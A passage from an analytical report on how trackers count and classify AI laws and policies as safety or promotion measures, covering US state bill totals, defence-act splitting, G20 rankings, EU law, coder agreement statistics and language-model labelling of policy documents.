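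Opponents of preemption also chose numbers that suited them. Winters and Weiland divide 1,000 AI bills by the nearly 250,000 bills that state legislators introduced in the previous legislative year, and get 0.4 per cent. That is a reasonable rough measure of how much attention AI gets compared with everything else on the agenda. It doesn't help much in a dispute about burdens on one industry, because the number of bills on unrelated subjects doesn't affect AI companies.

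The most direct reply from the other side came from Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and supports a broad federal law that overrides the states. In the newsletter essay *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), Ball concedes that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were "harmless", as Ball had said before, and that few were substantive. Ball argues that 2026 is different because by mid-January there were too many serious bills for one person to read closely, on subjects from pricing to chatbots, with several incompatible approaches to each subject.

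Ball also makes an argument that counting laws can't resolve. Many state laws apply to companies outside the state, and when states settle on a few different frameworks, as they did for data privacy, companies tend to follow the strictest one everywhere. One law from California could then matter more than 100 from elsewhere. Three contradictory state laws would make a stronger case for preemption than 300 compatible ones. Adler, arguing the opposite side, makes much the same point by asking critics to name the contradictions instead of citing the number of bills.

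White House adviser David Sacks cited 1,000 state AI bills in December 2025. By the spring of 2026 he was citing 1,200 and complaining that fifty states were going in fifty directions. Hayden (2026) responded in *Patchwork or Consensus*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, by counting 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, had rules specific to developers or deployers. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws in 14 states for the same three years, and MultiState lists 28 for 2025 alone. The number of laws that bind companies is therefore uncertain, but every count of them is far below the 1,000 bills that Sacks cited.

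Hayden also sees a growing consensus in the laws, because states keep legislating on the same subjects, with 82 deepfake laws in 38 states. But the count doesn't show consensus, since two states can both regulate chatbots and require different things. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, complains of such differences in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen's account of the 2026 chatbot laws partly supports both Hayden and Engine. Most of these laws build on the 2025 laws of California and New York, but the parties disagree about whether companies must verify users' ages.

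### The 2026 session

In March 2026, two broad trackers of state AI bills differed by a factor of nearly two. MultiState's tracker listed 1,561 bills in 45 states, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki (2026) saved that month, and had already passed its total for all of 2025. NCSL's tracker had just over 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia on 20 March, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Both totals have appeared in arguments for a national standard.

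Some of the growth may come from counting the same bills again. MultiState notes that 23 states let unfinished bills carry over from 2025 to 2026, so one bill can appear in both years' totals. On 1 February, JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) reported a law firm's list of 300 bills, about 130 of which had carried over from 2025. The firm had also narrowed its list to bills affecting private companies, so its 2026 total is hard to compare with its earlier ones.

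The number of enacted laws, by contrast, fell. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states, although the states that held back look much like the others in party control and in the federal broadband money they stood to lose. The mix of laws also changed. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, up from two in 2025, while Colorado cut back its broad law on algorithmic discrimination.

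The July figure is too low for the full year because California acts late. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, with many others still to decide. On 1 December the CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, said that nearly every state with a 2026 session had introduced a bill to regulate AI, and again called for a consistent national approach.

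Advanced-AI safety remained a tiny part of the total. A handful of states introduced bills like those of California and New York, and by July only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The Illinois measure adds yearly outside audits, similar to the inspections that the Lawfare article warned New York might require, which New York left out of its final law.

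## What counts as one policy?

Two trackers can include the same texts and still publish different totals if they divide those texts into policies differently. New York's paired bills in MultiState's totals were a small example of this.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle what counts as one policy. *Economic Policy Taxonomy* (2025) points out that economists use the word "policy" for a single action but also for inflation targeting, which a central bank may pursue by changing several interest rates and its reserve requirements. AI policy has the same ambiguity. The OECD's database accepts both strategies and programmes, so a government whose national strategy announces twelve programmes could end up with one entry or thirteen, depending on what its contact point files.

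### One defence act, 23 entries

Every year the US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises spending. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to more than 300,000 words, with AI provisions scattered among unrelated material. Arnold and colleagues explain that AGORA's staff call a law like this a "package" and make a separate entry for each distinct AI portion, usually a section. Stanford HAI's tally of G20 laws instead counts the whole act as one law.

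Digital Policy Alert, which supplies Stanford's records, counts policy changes and events in its own tracker, rather than either of those units. Events are steps in a policy's life, such as a consultation or an adoption. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* lists 23,243 events and 12,806 policy changes, or nearly two events per change. A chart of events would make a government that consults widely look busier than one that legislates without consultation.

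The US federal figures show the effect of splitting. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 entries from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 36 came from 19 ordinary laws, so the other 111 came from the period's five NDAAs. Counting each law once would reduce the total to 24 and the NDAAs' share from three-quarters to about a fifth. The second part of the same analysis opens by describing the entries as "147 AI-related laws", which is about six times the number of laws.

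The counting rule also affects trends. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 produced 23 entries and the one for 2026 produced 37, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA for CSET. That is a rise of 61 per cent in entries, but no rise under the one-law rule, because Congress passed one act each time. I would not call either count wrong, though the larger number depends partly on what else Congress attached to the bill. One of the 37 entries, on data and AI culture at diplomatic posts, is included because the 2026 act also carried the State Department's authorisation.

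AGORA's entries vary widely in scope because its staff split only mixed laws, leaving a law that is entirely about AI whole. The EU's AI Act, with its 113 articles, is one entry, and so is section 125 of the 2025 NDAA, which requires the Navy to name an official responsible for a type of autonomous vehicle. Scope also varies within the NDAA. Of its 23 entries, 22 are single sections, but the other is the whole subtitle devoted to AI, which covers the usability of military AI, computing infrastructure, budget planning and possible centres of excellence.

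### How the safety share moves

The 2025 act can also show what the unit does to a comparison of safety with promotion. The Emerging Technology Observatory's summaries of the 23 entries suggest that six are meant at least partly to reduce harm from AI:

- assessments of AI models for national security risks
- annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons
- a biodefence review that covers attacks using AI
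- a study of how to protect phones, including against AI-driven phishing
- a policy statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions
- a new AI Security Center in the National Security Agency

Most of the other 17 train staff, test drones or try out software. Six of 23 is 26 per cent.

The table shows the safety share of a hypothetical tracker that contains the act and 20 other AI laws. In the first case, ten of the other laws are safety measures, and in the second, two are.

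| Treatment of the defence act | 10 of the other 20 laws are safety measures | 2 of the other 20 are |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, labelled promotion | 48% | 10% |
| One entry, labelled safety | 52% | 14% |
| 23 entries, six labelled safety | 37% | 19% |

Splitting pulls a list's safety share towards the act's own 26 per cent, so it lowers the share for a list with many safety laws and raises it for a list with few. An analyst therefore can't correct for splitting by assuming that it always favours one side. The choice of labels also matters. A stricter reader who dropped the weapons reports and the phone study would get 33 and 14 per cent in the bottom row.

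The Observatory found that fewer of its 147 entries mention risks or harms than propose measures such as government support or convening. It reads this as a possible sign that Congress cares more about harnessing AI than about its downsides. That may be right, but three-quarters of the entries come from five defence acts, so the finding mostly reflects how Congress writes defence acts. The Observatory itself describes the collection as focused on national security. The list also omits the budget lines for buying military AI systems, and including them would probably lower the safety share further.

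### Is China level with Argentina?

Stanford HAI's ranking of G20 countries is the best-known result of the one-law rule. The United States ranks first with 25 laws and South Korea second with 17. Near the bottom are Brazil with three, Australia with two, and Argentina, Canada, China and India with one each. Russia has five, as many as Germany, although a remark beside the chart says Russia passed few laws or none. Our World in Data's version lists 18 countries, four of them with no laws. It omits Indonesia, a G20 member, and a reader could easily take a missing country for one that has done nothing.

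The American figure is roughly consistent with AGORA, whose entries trace back to 24 federal laws over a shorter period. A gap of that size is unsurprising because the two lists differ in scope.

China's figure may well be an accurate count of statutes, but it looks wrong because China governs AI largely through rules that ministries issue without a vote by the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the four most important rules jointly with other ministries.

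| Chinese rule | In force from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank or filter content |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, the companies that supply their technology, and their users |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
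| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | AI services, platforms that spread their output, app stores, and users who post it |

A count of statutes misses all of these. It also misses the national standards that fill in technical detail, some of which CSET has translated, and newer instruments such as the rules on AI agents that Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) reported in June. The interim measures on generative AI have a gap that matters for anyone interested in the most capable systems, because they don't cover an organisation that builds a model and keeps it for internal use.

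Counting these four ministry rules would raise China's total from one to five, level with Germany and Russia. A consistent count would also have to include agency rules from other countries, which would increase the United States' lead. Stanford HAI counts 58 AI-related regulations from US federal agencies in 2025 alone, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President.

That wouldn't show that the United States regulates AI more heavily. Stanford's examples from 2025 include an order on AI education for young people, an order to promote AI exports, and an export-control rule that the Trump administration withdrew that May. Another is the order that replaced President Biden's 2023 framework for safe AI development, so removing a safety policy adds to the count of AI regulations. Each of the four Chinese rules, by contrast, puts duties on companies that offer AI products. Counting more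 legal forms fixes the omission but doesn't make the documents comparable.

The chart can support a claim about how often national legislatures have passed laws that deal with AI, but not a claim that China has done as little about AI as Argentina.

### Who gets the EU's laws?

European law raises a similar problem. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without any national parliament passing it. A tracker can count it once, under the EU, or 27 times, once for each country, or it can leave it out and count only national laws, as Stanford's ranking does.

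Digital Policy Alert lists the EU as a separate jurisdiction, which suits readers who want to measure how much lawmaking is going on, because each law appears once, under the institution that made it. But France, Germany and Italy then seem to have no general AI rules beyond their own statutes, although the AI Act applies in all three.

Counting the EU AI Act once for each member state suits a company that wants to know which rules it faces in Portugal or Poland, but it is a bad way to build a world total. If a tracker has 100 laws, 30 of them safety measures, adding the Act once as a safety measure brings the safety share to 31 per cent. Adding it 27 times brings the share to 45 per cent and makes one EU law look like 27 national ones.

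Leaving EU law out makes sense for studying what national parliaments chose to do on their own, but a national law may still be a response to EU law. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, sets national principles and penalties and is aligned with the AI Act.

EU directives cause the reverse distortion. A directive sets a goal that each member state writes into its own law, so the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software, could lead to 27 national statutes. The much longer AI Act did not have to be written into national law. A tracker of national laws would therefore record up to 27 entries for the directive and none for the act, mainly because the two take different legal forms.

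A tracker should apply the same rule to Europe and other federations. If the AI Act counts for Portugal, a US federal law should count for Ohio. Stanford's G20 chart is consistent because it counts only laws passed by national legislatures. It therefore misses state laws in the United States, EU laws in Europe and ministry rules in China. California has 62 AI laws, more than twice the federal total.

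### Long documents collect more labels

The choice of unit also determines how much text a label covers. When AGORA launched, its annotators read each document and decided whether each of 77 codes applied anywhere in it. In May 2024, the median document had 8 codes and the average was 10.2, with a range from 0 to 43. The document with 43 codes counted once in each of 43 subject totals.

Length alone can make an act more likely to receive a safety code. Suppose that each page of AI legislation has a 5 per cent chance of containing something that qualifies for the code. If pages are independent, an act of *n* pages receives the code with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for a two-page act and 95 per cent for a 60-page act, even though both are equally concerned with safety page for page. The real effect is probably weaker because drafters group related material together, but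 longer acts would still be more likely to receive the code.

If a whole document receives a code for anything it contains, a country that legislates in a few long acts will seem less selective in its priorities than one that passes many short acts. The AI Act, for example, is mostly restrictions and duties, but its chapter on supporting innovation would be enough for it to receive promotion codes.

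AGORA has since changed its method. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that screeners now divide most documents into segments, often sections, and annotators label each one separately. An analyst can then report that 3 of a law's 60 segments, or 5 per cent, deal with safety, rather than only that the law addresses safety somewhere. The analyst can also exclude segments that annotators marked as unrelated to AI or as having no practical effect, such as preambles.

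The change helps only people who use the segment data. The dataset's main table still gives each document every label that applies to any of its segments, so counting labels there produces the same inflation as before. A minority of documents are labeled only as a whole, and mixing them with the rest makes those documents look broader than they are.

Segment labels can also undercount safety provisions, because annotators judge each segment alone, without following its cross-references. If section 4 of a law requires safety tests and section 9 sets a fine for "a violation of section 4", section 9 may get no safety label, even though the fine enforces the testing requirement. The segment table would then show one safety section and an unrelated penalty.

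### Matching the unit to the question

Counting each law as one policy works for questions about a legislature's output, since each bill needs a vote whether it has one AI provision or thirty. It doesn't work when a legislature packs its business into a few huge bills, as Congress does with defence.

Counting sections works better for questions about content, such as what Congress has told the Pentagon to do about AI. It also helps readers find specific rules, such as those on autonomous weapons, without searching a 300,000-word document. But the total depends on drafting style and the rule for splitting laws into sections, so comparing countries is risky unless the same people apply the same rule to every country's laws.

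Counting whole documents, whatever their legal form, helps show when a government first acted on a subject, but it is a poor way to rank priorities because guidelines are so easy to publish.

A study of what a government funds or runs should count programmes. It needs a rule for nested programmes so that a strategy with twelve parts isn't counted as thirteen separate efforts.

The best unit for measuring the burden on companies is the single obligation, which specifies who must do what. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, sort AI rules from around the world by the entities they regulate and the requirements they impose. This lets researchers compare a Chinese ministry rule with an EU regulation without first deciding whether the two have equal legal rank. Counting obligations is slow, and researchers must still decide where one ends and another begins, because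 a duty to test a model and publish the results could be one obligation or two. The count also gives a duty to label images the same weight as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

A good reason for choosing any of these units is that it suits the question and works for every country on the list. Splitting defence acts makes sense when users need to find the AI parts among unrelated subjects, but that doesn't justify using the resulting count to compare Congress with Japan's parliament. Convenience can also be an honest reason if the analyst tries a second unit and reports whether the answer changes. The United States would probably still lead the G20 under a second unit, but the safety share in the defence act example would change.

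If a tracker has to use one unit, there is a practical reason to use sections rather than whole laws: an analyst can group sections into laws but can't recover the sections from a list of laws. AGORA keeps the entries from each year's NDAA in a separate collection, so anyone who prefers to count each law once can treat the 37 entries for 2026 as one.

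## How are policies coded as safety or promotion?

Neither AGORA nor the OECD's database has a field that marks an entry as a safety measure or a promotion measure. To compare safety and promotion policies, an analyst must either build that label from fields that serve other purposes or reread the documents and code them under new rules.

### The labels that trackers already have

At its launch in 2024, AGORA had 77 codes in five groups. The table shows one code from each group, with sample text that Arnold and colleagues say would justify using it.

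| Group | What its codes record | A code and its sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Traits of an AI system that make harm more likely | Bias: a ban on hiring software without a recent bias audit |
| Harms | Damage that a document aims to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety: clinical tests of a device that detects gastrointestinal lesions |
| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI | Evaluation: performance targets for bringing AI into US military operations |
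| Incentives for compliance | Rewards and penalties | Access to business opportunities: a public purchasing goal that favours certified companies |
| Application domains | The sector concerned | Transportation: regular reviews of unmanned vessels for the Coast Guard |

It is hard to sort documents into safety and promotion using these codes. An analyst could build a safety label from the first two groups by counting every document with a risk or harm code as a safety measure. Documents that set up pilot projects or offer government support would then count as promotion measures. But the Evaluation code applies both to a section that tells the Pentagon to measure its progress in adopting AI and to a law that makes developers test their models for dangerous abilities. One paragraph on biased hiring software is also enough to give a long act on research grants the Bias code, so the whole act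 would count as a safety measure.

The codes work well for their intended purpose, which is to help someone find, for example, every document that requires an audit. Analysts can also use them to compare safety with promotion if they publish which codes they count in each category. Readers can then move Evaluation from one category to the other and check whether the result changes.

The OECD's categories are even less suited to comparing safety with promotion. When Aaronson studied the database in 2022, it sorted policies by form, into strategies, funded programmes, new public bodies and laws. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* promises better filters in the redesigned version, but filtering by form would not show whether a policy is meant for safety or promotion. Counting laws as safety and funded programmes as promotion would misclassify some policies, putting Japan's act on AI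 research and development under safety and a grant for research on how to control advanced AI under promotion.

### One label, several labels or shares of text

South Korea's framework act, in force since January 2026, is hard to code as either safety or promotion because it covers both. Stanford HAI describes it as the legal basis for government support of AI and for safeguards that promote public trust. The act had 43 articles when the National Assembly passed it in December 2024. Articles 13 to 26 help the industry with training data, start-ups, skilled staff and data centres. Articles 27 to 36 deal with ethics and trust, and require companies to tell users about generative AI, manage the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. The other 19 articles include definitions, a national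 plan, a committee and penalties.

| Coding method | Safety | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| One label, chosen by the longer part | 0 | 1 |
| One label, safety if companies get new duties | 1 | 0 |
| Several labels allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Share of articles | 23% | 33% |

If each document gets one label, the shares add up to 100 per cent, so political scientists who track legislative agendas often give each item a single main topic. But a law with two purposes then needs a tie-break rule. Two careful teams with different tie-break rules would report opposite purposes for South Korea's main AI law, even though the coders within each team could agree every time.

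Allowing several labels per document removes the need for a tie-break, but the labels don't show how much of the document concerns each goal. The Korean act would get the same labels as one with 40 articles on subsidies and a single article on safety tests. The labels can also outnumber the documents. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) labelled US federal regulations "expansive" if they aimed to increase AI capacity and "restrictive" if they aimed to curtail it, and a regulation could be both or neither. For 2023, the team assigned 13 labels to 11 regulations, so at least two regulations had both.

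Measuring shares of text preserves the proportions of safety and promotion within a document, but it requires many more coding decisions. In the Korean act, Article 12 provides for an AI safety research institute but is outside the chapter on trust. Counting it as safety raises the safety share from 23 to 26 per cent. Article 30 is in that chapter, but it has the government help companies that want to verify or certify their systems, which is partly a subsidy. Counting only advanced-AI safety would give a share of about 5 per cent, from Article 12 and the article on systems trained with the most computing power.

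The share of text is also a poor measure of importance, since one line that allows a regulator to withdraw a product can matter more than a chapter of principles. For counting laws, the least misleading option that takes little work is probably a third label, "mixed". It doesn't need a tie-break, and the size of the mixed group shows how much of the comparison depends on laws that fit both categories.

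### What "safety" covers

Safety is a less stable category than promotion because people use the word for several different problems. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a Brown University and ACLU study, sorts 1,804 state and federal bills into seven subject clusters. The only cluster with "safety" in its name is Social Media Safety, which holds 106 bills, many of them limits on children's use of social media. A Vermont bill on safety standards for "inherently dangerous" AI systems is in the consumer protection cluster. A Tennessee bill on school safety is in the education cluster, which includes AI that looks for weapons in schools.

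At least four meanings are in use, then, and AGORA's sample codes add another example of one of them:

- protecting children, as in limits on social media and companion chatbots
- product safety, as in clinical tests of a medical device that uses AI
- security, which ranges from weapons detection in schools to limits on which countries can buy advanced chips
- severe harm from the most capable systems, as in California's SB 53

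A government can tighten one kind of safety policy while loosening another. President Trump replaced the Biden administration's framework for safe AI development in January 2025. In May he signed the Take It Down Act on intimate images, and his December order against state AI laws left room for states to legislate on child safety. A single safety total combines these decisions, so it could rise in a year when rules for the most capable systems disappeared. Separate totals for the four kinds of safety policy would show both changes.

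Keywords become even less reliable when governments change their vocabulary. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it.

Suppose the British and American institutes each publish ten documents a year, and the words "AI safety" appear in them only as part of the institutes' names. A search for the phrase finds 20 documents in the year before the institutes were renamed and none in the year after. Adding "security" to the search recovers the ten British documents, along with many about defence and computer networks, but none of the American ones. Someone who codes by name might even move the American institute to promotion because its new name includes "innovation".

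Much of the institutes' work continued under their new names. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists CAISI as the successor to the US safety institute and as the home of the federal standards agency's AI evaluations and of partnerships to assess frontier models. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's early-access programme in May 2026. When Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the British institute's new name, he said its work would not change.

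The British institute's remit did narrow, however. In 2023 it ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The 2025 announcement concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it ruled out a focus on freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute kept the part of its remit closest to advanced-AI safety.

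The American change went further. The Commerce Department told CAISI to agree voluntary tests with companies and to look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which continues the old work. It also asked the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome for American companies. The last task is promotion under almost any definition. A coder who goes by the name would record that safety work ended in June 2025, and one who treats CAISI as the old institute renamed would miss the new task. Coding each task separately avoids both errors, but it doesn't show whether the institute's budget grew or shrank.

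### How often do coders agree?

To measure reliability, researchers have a second coder label some of the same documents and then compare the labels. The results are easy to misread when the category is rare. Suppose two coders each tag five of the same 100 documents as safety measures, but have only two of those documents in common. Their labels match on 94 of the 100 documents, even though they disagree on six of the eight that at least one of them tagged as safety.

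| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: not safety | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The coders gave the same answer on 94 documents, so raw agreement is 94 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the 92 documents that neither of them tagged. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

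corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two most relevant statistics use this formula with different estimates of chance agreement. Cohen's kappa estimates it by assuming that each coder assigns labels at random, in the proportions that coder actually used. Both coders would then choose "safety" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and "not safety" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, which most researchers would call weak.

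Gwet's AC1 assumes that coders guess only on some documents, and that they guess less when nearly everything falls into one category. For the same 100 pairs of labels, its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. AC1 is therefore (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or about 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent.

One argument for AC1 is that kappa can drop close to zero simply because a category is rare, even when coders disagree on only six documents in 100 and have mostly understood the instructions. But AC1 is a bad guide to whether anyone can find the safety documents. A third coder who tagged nothing, without opening a single document, would have 95 per cent raw agreement with coder A and an AC1 of about 0.95, both higher than coder B's scores, but a kappa of zero.

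The simplest check on a count of safety measures is the share of safety tags that match. The two coders each tagged five documents as safety measures but agreed on only two, so four of the ten tags match, or 40 per cent. A chart of totals would make their coding look perfectly consistent, but they tagged eight different documents between them, and the totals don't show which of those are safety measures.

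AGORA's own test has the same weakness. Two separate pairs of staff labeled the same 21 documents on all 77 codes. Arnold and colleagues report that agreement between the pairs, measured by AC1, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across codes. They chose AC1 because most codes apply to few documents, and they describe agreement as generally substantial but variable.

The bottom of that range is low. A code scores 0.43 if, for example, the pairs agree on 15 of the 21 documents and apply the code to about half of them. A score at the top can also mislead. A code that applies to one document in 50 has about a two in three chance of not appearing in 21 documents. If both pairs leave it blank throughout, its AC1 is 1, but that doesn't show they would recognise the code when it appeared. The paper gives the range without naming the codes at either end, so readers can't tell where the codes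 most relevant to safety fall.

The test also allows a rough estimate of how many codes match. The paper reports a second statistic, which it calls Guilford's g, that averages 91.4 and falls as low as 71.4. These figures are almost certainly plain percentages of agreement, since 15 out of 21 is 71.4 per cent and the true g can never be higher than AC1 for a yes-or-no label. If so, the pairs disagreed on about 139 of their 1,617 decisions. AGORA's documents averaged 10.2 codes each in 2024. If the test documents were typical, each pair applied about 214 codes, of which about 145 matched.

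On that estimate, roughly one code in three would not have appeared if the other pair had done the coding. That is good enough for a search tool, because a user looking for documents on bias will find most of them, but it is a large error for comparing two countries with ten safety documents each.

### Keywords, topic models, people and language models

A keyword search gives the same result every time, but it also picks up documents that have little to do with AI. Stanford HAI finds US federal AI regulations by searching the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for "artificial intelligence". For 2023 the search returned 25 regulations. The team then rated each one's relevance and found that 14 mentioned AI only in passing. A keyword search also can't distinguish "developers must test their models" from "no state may require developers to test their models".

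Pham and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem with stricter rules. Their search terms included "facial recognition" and "deep fake". To be included, a bill that contained only terms like these had to use them often enough, either in total or relative to its length. That rule excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once.

The researchers then grouped the bills with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds sets of words that often occur together and describes each bill as a mixture of those sets. This produced 12 topics, which they merged by hand into seven clusters. They assigned each bill to every topic that made up at least a quarter of its mixture and excluded the 45 bills that had no such topic. The remaining 1,759 bills have 2,166 cluster assignments, because some belong to more than one cluster. Synthetic content, such as deepfakes, has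 the most bills (542), followed by AI task forces (531) and education (335).

This is a quick way to see what legislators write about, but none of the seven clusters is about promotion. The method can't easily produce one, because a bill that restricts an AI system and a bill that protects companies from such restrictions use much the same vocabulary. The researchers also left out about 89 budget and fiscal bills because these cover too many subjects, but some of the public money for AI is likely to be in them. They cut the 245 longest bills down to the passages around their keywords, leaving 23 per cent of the words on average. These choices suit a map of subjects, which is what the team wanted, but anyone who reused the clusters to compare safety with promotion would probably undercount promotion.

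Human coders can follow negations, cross-references and exceptions, and can notice when a category makes no sense, but they are slow. In July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully annotated documents and another 278 that had passed screening but were not yet fully annotated. A growing backlog can distort a trend because recent documents are missing from the totals until someone annotates them.

Language models now remove most of that delay. They can read a whole statute, apply a written codebook to each section and quote the passage behind every label, and Arnold and colleagues planned in 2024 to test them for AGORA's annotations. Unlike topic models, they can code stance. But a model instructed to "label this as safety or promotion" without a definition will apply one of the four meanings of safety, and it may apply the same one every time. Its labels would then be very consistent even if the team meant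 a different kind of safety. A new version of the model may also label differently, so the team should recode all the old documents whenever it switches, which is easy with software but rarely possible with human coders.

Checking a model on a rare category takes a lot of human reading. Suppose a model tags 60 of 1,000 documents as advanced-AI safety. Two people read all 60 and accept 45. They also read a random 100 of the other 940 and find one that the model missed. At that rate, the model would have missed about nine documents, and the true total would be about 54. But with only one miss found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50, so the true total could be as high as 95. The estimate becomes useful only if people read several hundred of the rejected documents, or concentrate on those that were hardest for the model to classify.

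### A flat count during a change of direction

The number of US federal AI regulations barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though federal AI policy changed direction. Stanford HAI counted 59 for 2024, up from 25 for 2023, and its next report counted 58 for 2025. In 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on safe AI development and told agencies to suspend or rescind actions under it that conflicted with the new policy.

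The two numbers come from different editions, and the Stanford team has changed its methods between editions before, so they may not be comparable. The federal series looks more consistent across editions than the global one. The 2024 and 2025 editions both give 25 regulations for 2023 and describe the same keyword search. The 2026 chapter doesn't give a figure for 2024 or describe its search. But it starts from one regulation in 2016, as the earlier editions do, and it calls the pace since 2022 steady, which would be odd if the team had revised the 2024 figure by much. The count was probably flat, and a difference of one is too small to show a rise or a fall.

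The mix of agencies issuing the regulations changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulations in 2025. In 2024 the health department led with 14, followed by two agencies with seven each, so the Executive Office issued seven at most. The rest of the government therefore issued at least 52 regulations in 2024 and only 30 in 2025, a fall of more than 40 per cent that was offset by presidential orders.

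Each edition also describes a few regulations in detail, and these can be sorted by what they do.

| What the regulation does | 2024 | 2025, under Biden | 2025, under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds limits on AI, chips, data or investment | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains how an existing law applies to AI | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Supports AI development or use | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Removes limits, or attacks those of the states | 0 | 0 | 2 |

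Stanford's editors picked these 12 examples, so the proportions don't describe all 117 regulations. Still, every example from Trump's administration promotes AI or removes limits, and all five from 2024 add limits or apply existing ones. The unlabelled count gives them all the same weight and puts Biden's last three weeks in the same bar as Trump's first eleven months.

Stanford HAI's AI Index used to publish labels marking regulations as expansive or restrictive, which would have shown the change. It counted four expansive regulations and one restrictive one in 2020, and three expansive and ten restrictive in 2023. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI still promises an analysis of "regulatory intent", but the section on federal regulations breaks the total down only by agency, as it does in the 2026 edition.

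The old labels would have needed some changes before they could be used to measure safety and promotion. Stanford HAI's 2024 edition counted mostly restrictive American regulations in 2023, but 12 expansive and eight restrictive ones for the European Union, the reverse of the usual picture. One likely reason is export control. Foreign trade was the most common subject among the American regulations that the team coded, and a limit on selling chips to China restricts AI there to protect an American lead. The "restrictive" label doesn't distinguish whose AI a rule restricts or why. The EU's list had more on science and technology, and two of its earliest highly relevant regulations had set up funding programmes.

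Two separate fields would work better. One would record the purpose of the policy a document concerns, as safety, promotion, mixed or neither. The other would record whether the document strengthens, weakens or doesn't change that policy. Trump's order replacing the Biden framework and Colorado's postponement of its discrimination law would then both be labeled as weakening safety policy, and a cut to an AI research grant as weakening promotion policy. The number of documents that strengthen safety policy minus the number that weaken it could go down, which an ordinary total of policies can't do.

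The fields also need dates. The export-control rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025 still counts as one of that year's 58 regulations, although it was gone for most of the year.

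## What do maps of the risks covered in AI documents show?

Georgetown designed AGORA's codes to help people find documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the harms AI might do, has worked with Georgetown to relabel the archive by type of risk. The new labels let readers see which risks governments write about and which they leave out. The resulting map looks more like a list of priorities than a count of AI laws does. Researchers have used it to suggest that American policy pays too little attention to AI in banks and hospitals, and that legislators are ready to put resources into making AI models safe.

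### How the map works

The map uses 24 types of risk, drawn from a review of 74 earlier frameworks that together listed 1,725 risks, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They include discrimination, leaks of private data, "multi-agent" risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Because every category is a risk, the map can rank risks against one another but can't compare safety with the promotion of AI.

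A language model labels the documents. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET reports that the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then ran it on more than 950 documents from the archive. By April 2026, the number of documents had passed 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

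Testing a model on six documents may be enough to weed out a poor one, but it reveals little about whether the model recognises rare risks. Only about one US federal document in 18 mentions the risk that an AI system will pursue its own goals. If the team had picked its six test documents at random from a similar pool, there would have been a 71 per cent chance that none mentioned this risk. The test would then not have shown whether a model recognises it.

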